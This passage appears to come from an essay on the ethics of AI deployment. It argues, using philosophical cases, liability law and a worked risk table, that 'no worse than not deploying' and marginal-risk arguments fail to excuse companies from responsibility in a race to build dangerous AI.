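Deploying a system might be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, writing about exploitation, defended what he called the non-worseness claim. Suppose a company is free not to build a factory in a poor country. It builds one and pays very low wages, and the workers accept because their other options are worse. According to the claim, building the factory can't be morally worse than staying away, as long as the workers benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers.

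Critics answer that an act can be wrong even if it is better than another act that would have been permissible. The philosopher Joe Horton discusses a case in which two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and a passerby can save one or both of them only by sacrificing both arms. It would be permissible to do nothing. But it seems wrong to save only one child when the same sacrifice would save both, even though saving one is better for that child and no worse for the other than doing nothing.

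Suppose a company offers a free AI legal adviser to people who can't afford a lawyer. The adviser misses an important deadline in 10% of cases, and the company could reduce this to 1% for a few cents per user. Users are better off with the adviser than without it, and the company had no duty to offer one, but leaving the fault in is still hard to defend. The no-worse argument doesn't excuse the company from making such a cheap improvement.

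The non-worseness claim requires consent and no harm to outsiders, so it gives even less support to the marginal form of the argument. People who might die in an engineered pandemic never agreed to the release of a model that could help cause one.

Another problem arises when a harm has several sufficient causes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway, so if that were a defense, nobody would be responsible. Some courts therefore hold every owner liable. AI companies might face similar claims if they weaken a known safeguard because a rival did.

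If a laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of another equally careless laboratory doesn't make it acceptable. The second laboratory also barely reduces the first one's marginal risk. With both open, the chance of at least one pandemic in a given month is 1.99%, and closing either would reduce it by 0.99 percentage points.

The calculation changes when the danger is almost certain to arise anyway. Suppose three companies are each 80% likely to develop an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making it safe. Each company is equally likely to be first, and the first such AI determines the outcome. The next table compares this case with one in which each company is only 1% likely to develop such an AI.

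| Number of companies | Risk of catastrophe if each is 1% likely to succeed | Risk of catastrophe if each is 80% likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 89.3% |

Three companies each contribute about a third of the risk only when the risk is small. In the right-hand column, the third company adds only 2.9 points.

But each of the three companies can call itself the third and truthfully say that its withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points. Those reductions add up to less than 9 points, while withdrawal by all three would remove all 89. A rule that judges each company only by its own marginal risk would therefore hold nobody responsible for most of the risk. The calculation also leaves out that another competitor may make it harder to reach an agreement to stop.

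A more careful company could reduce the risk by joining, but safeguards only slightly better than a careless competitor's would not be enough. If the third company had a 50% chance of making its AI safe, total risk would fall from 86.4% with two companies to about 76%, because it might build its AI before a more dangerous rival did. This is close to Anthropic's reasoning. To avoid increasing the risk, the company would need about a 19% chance of success, nearly twice that of its rivals. If each company were only 1% likely to build such an AI, the newcomer would need about a 99% chance of making it safe, because its rivals would rarely have built one anyway.
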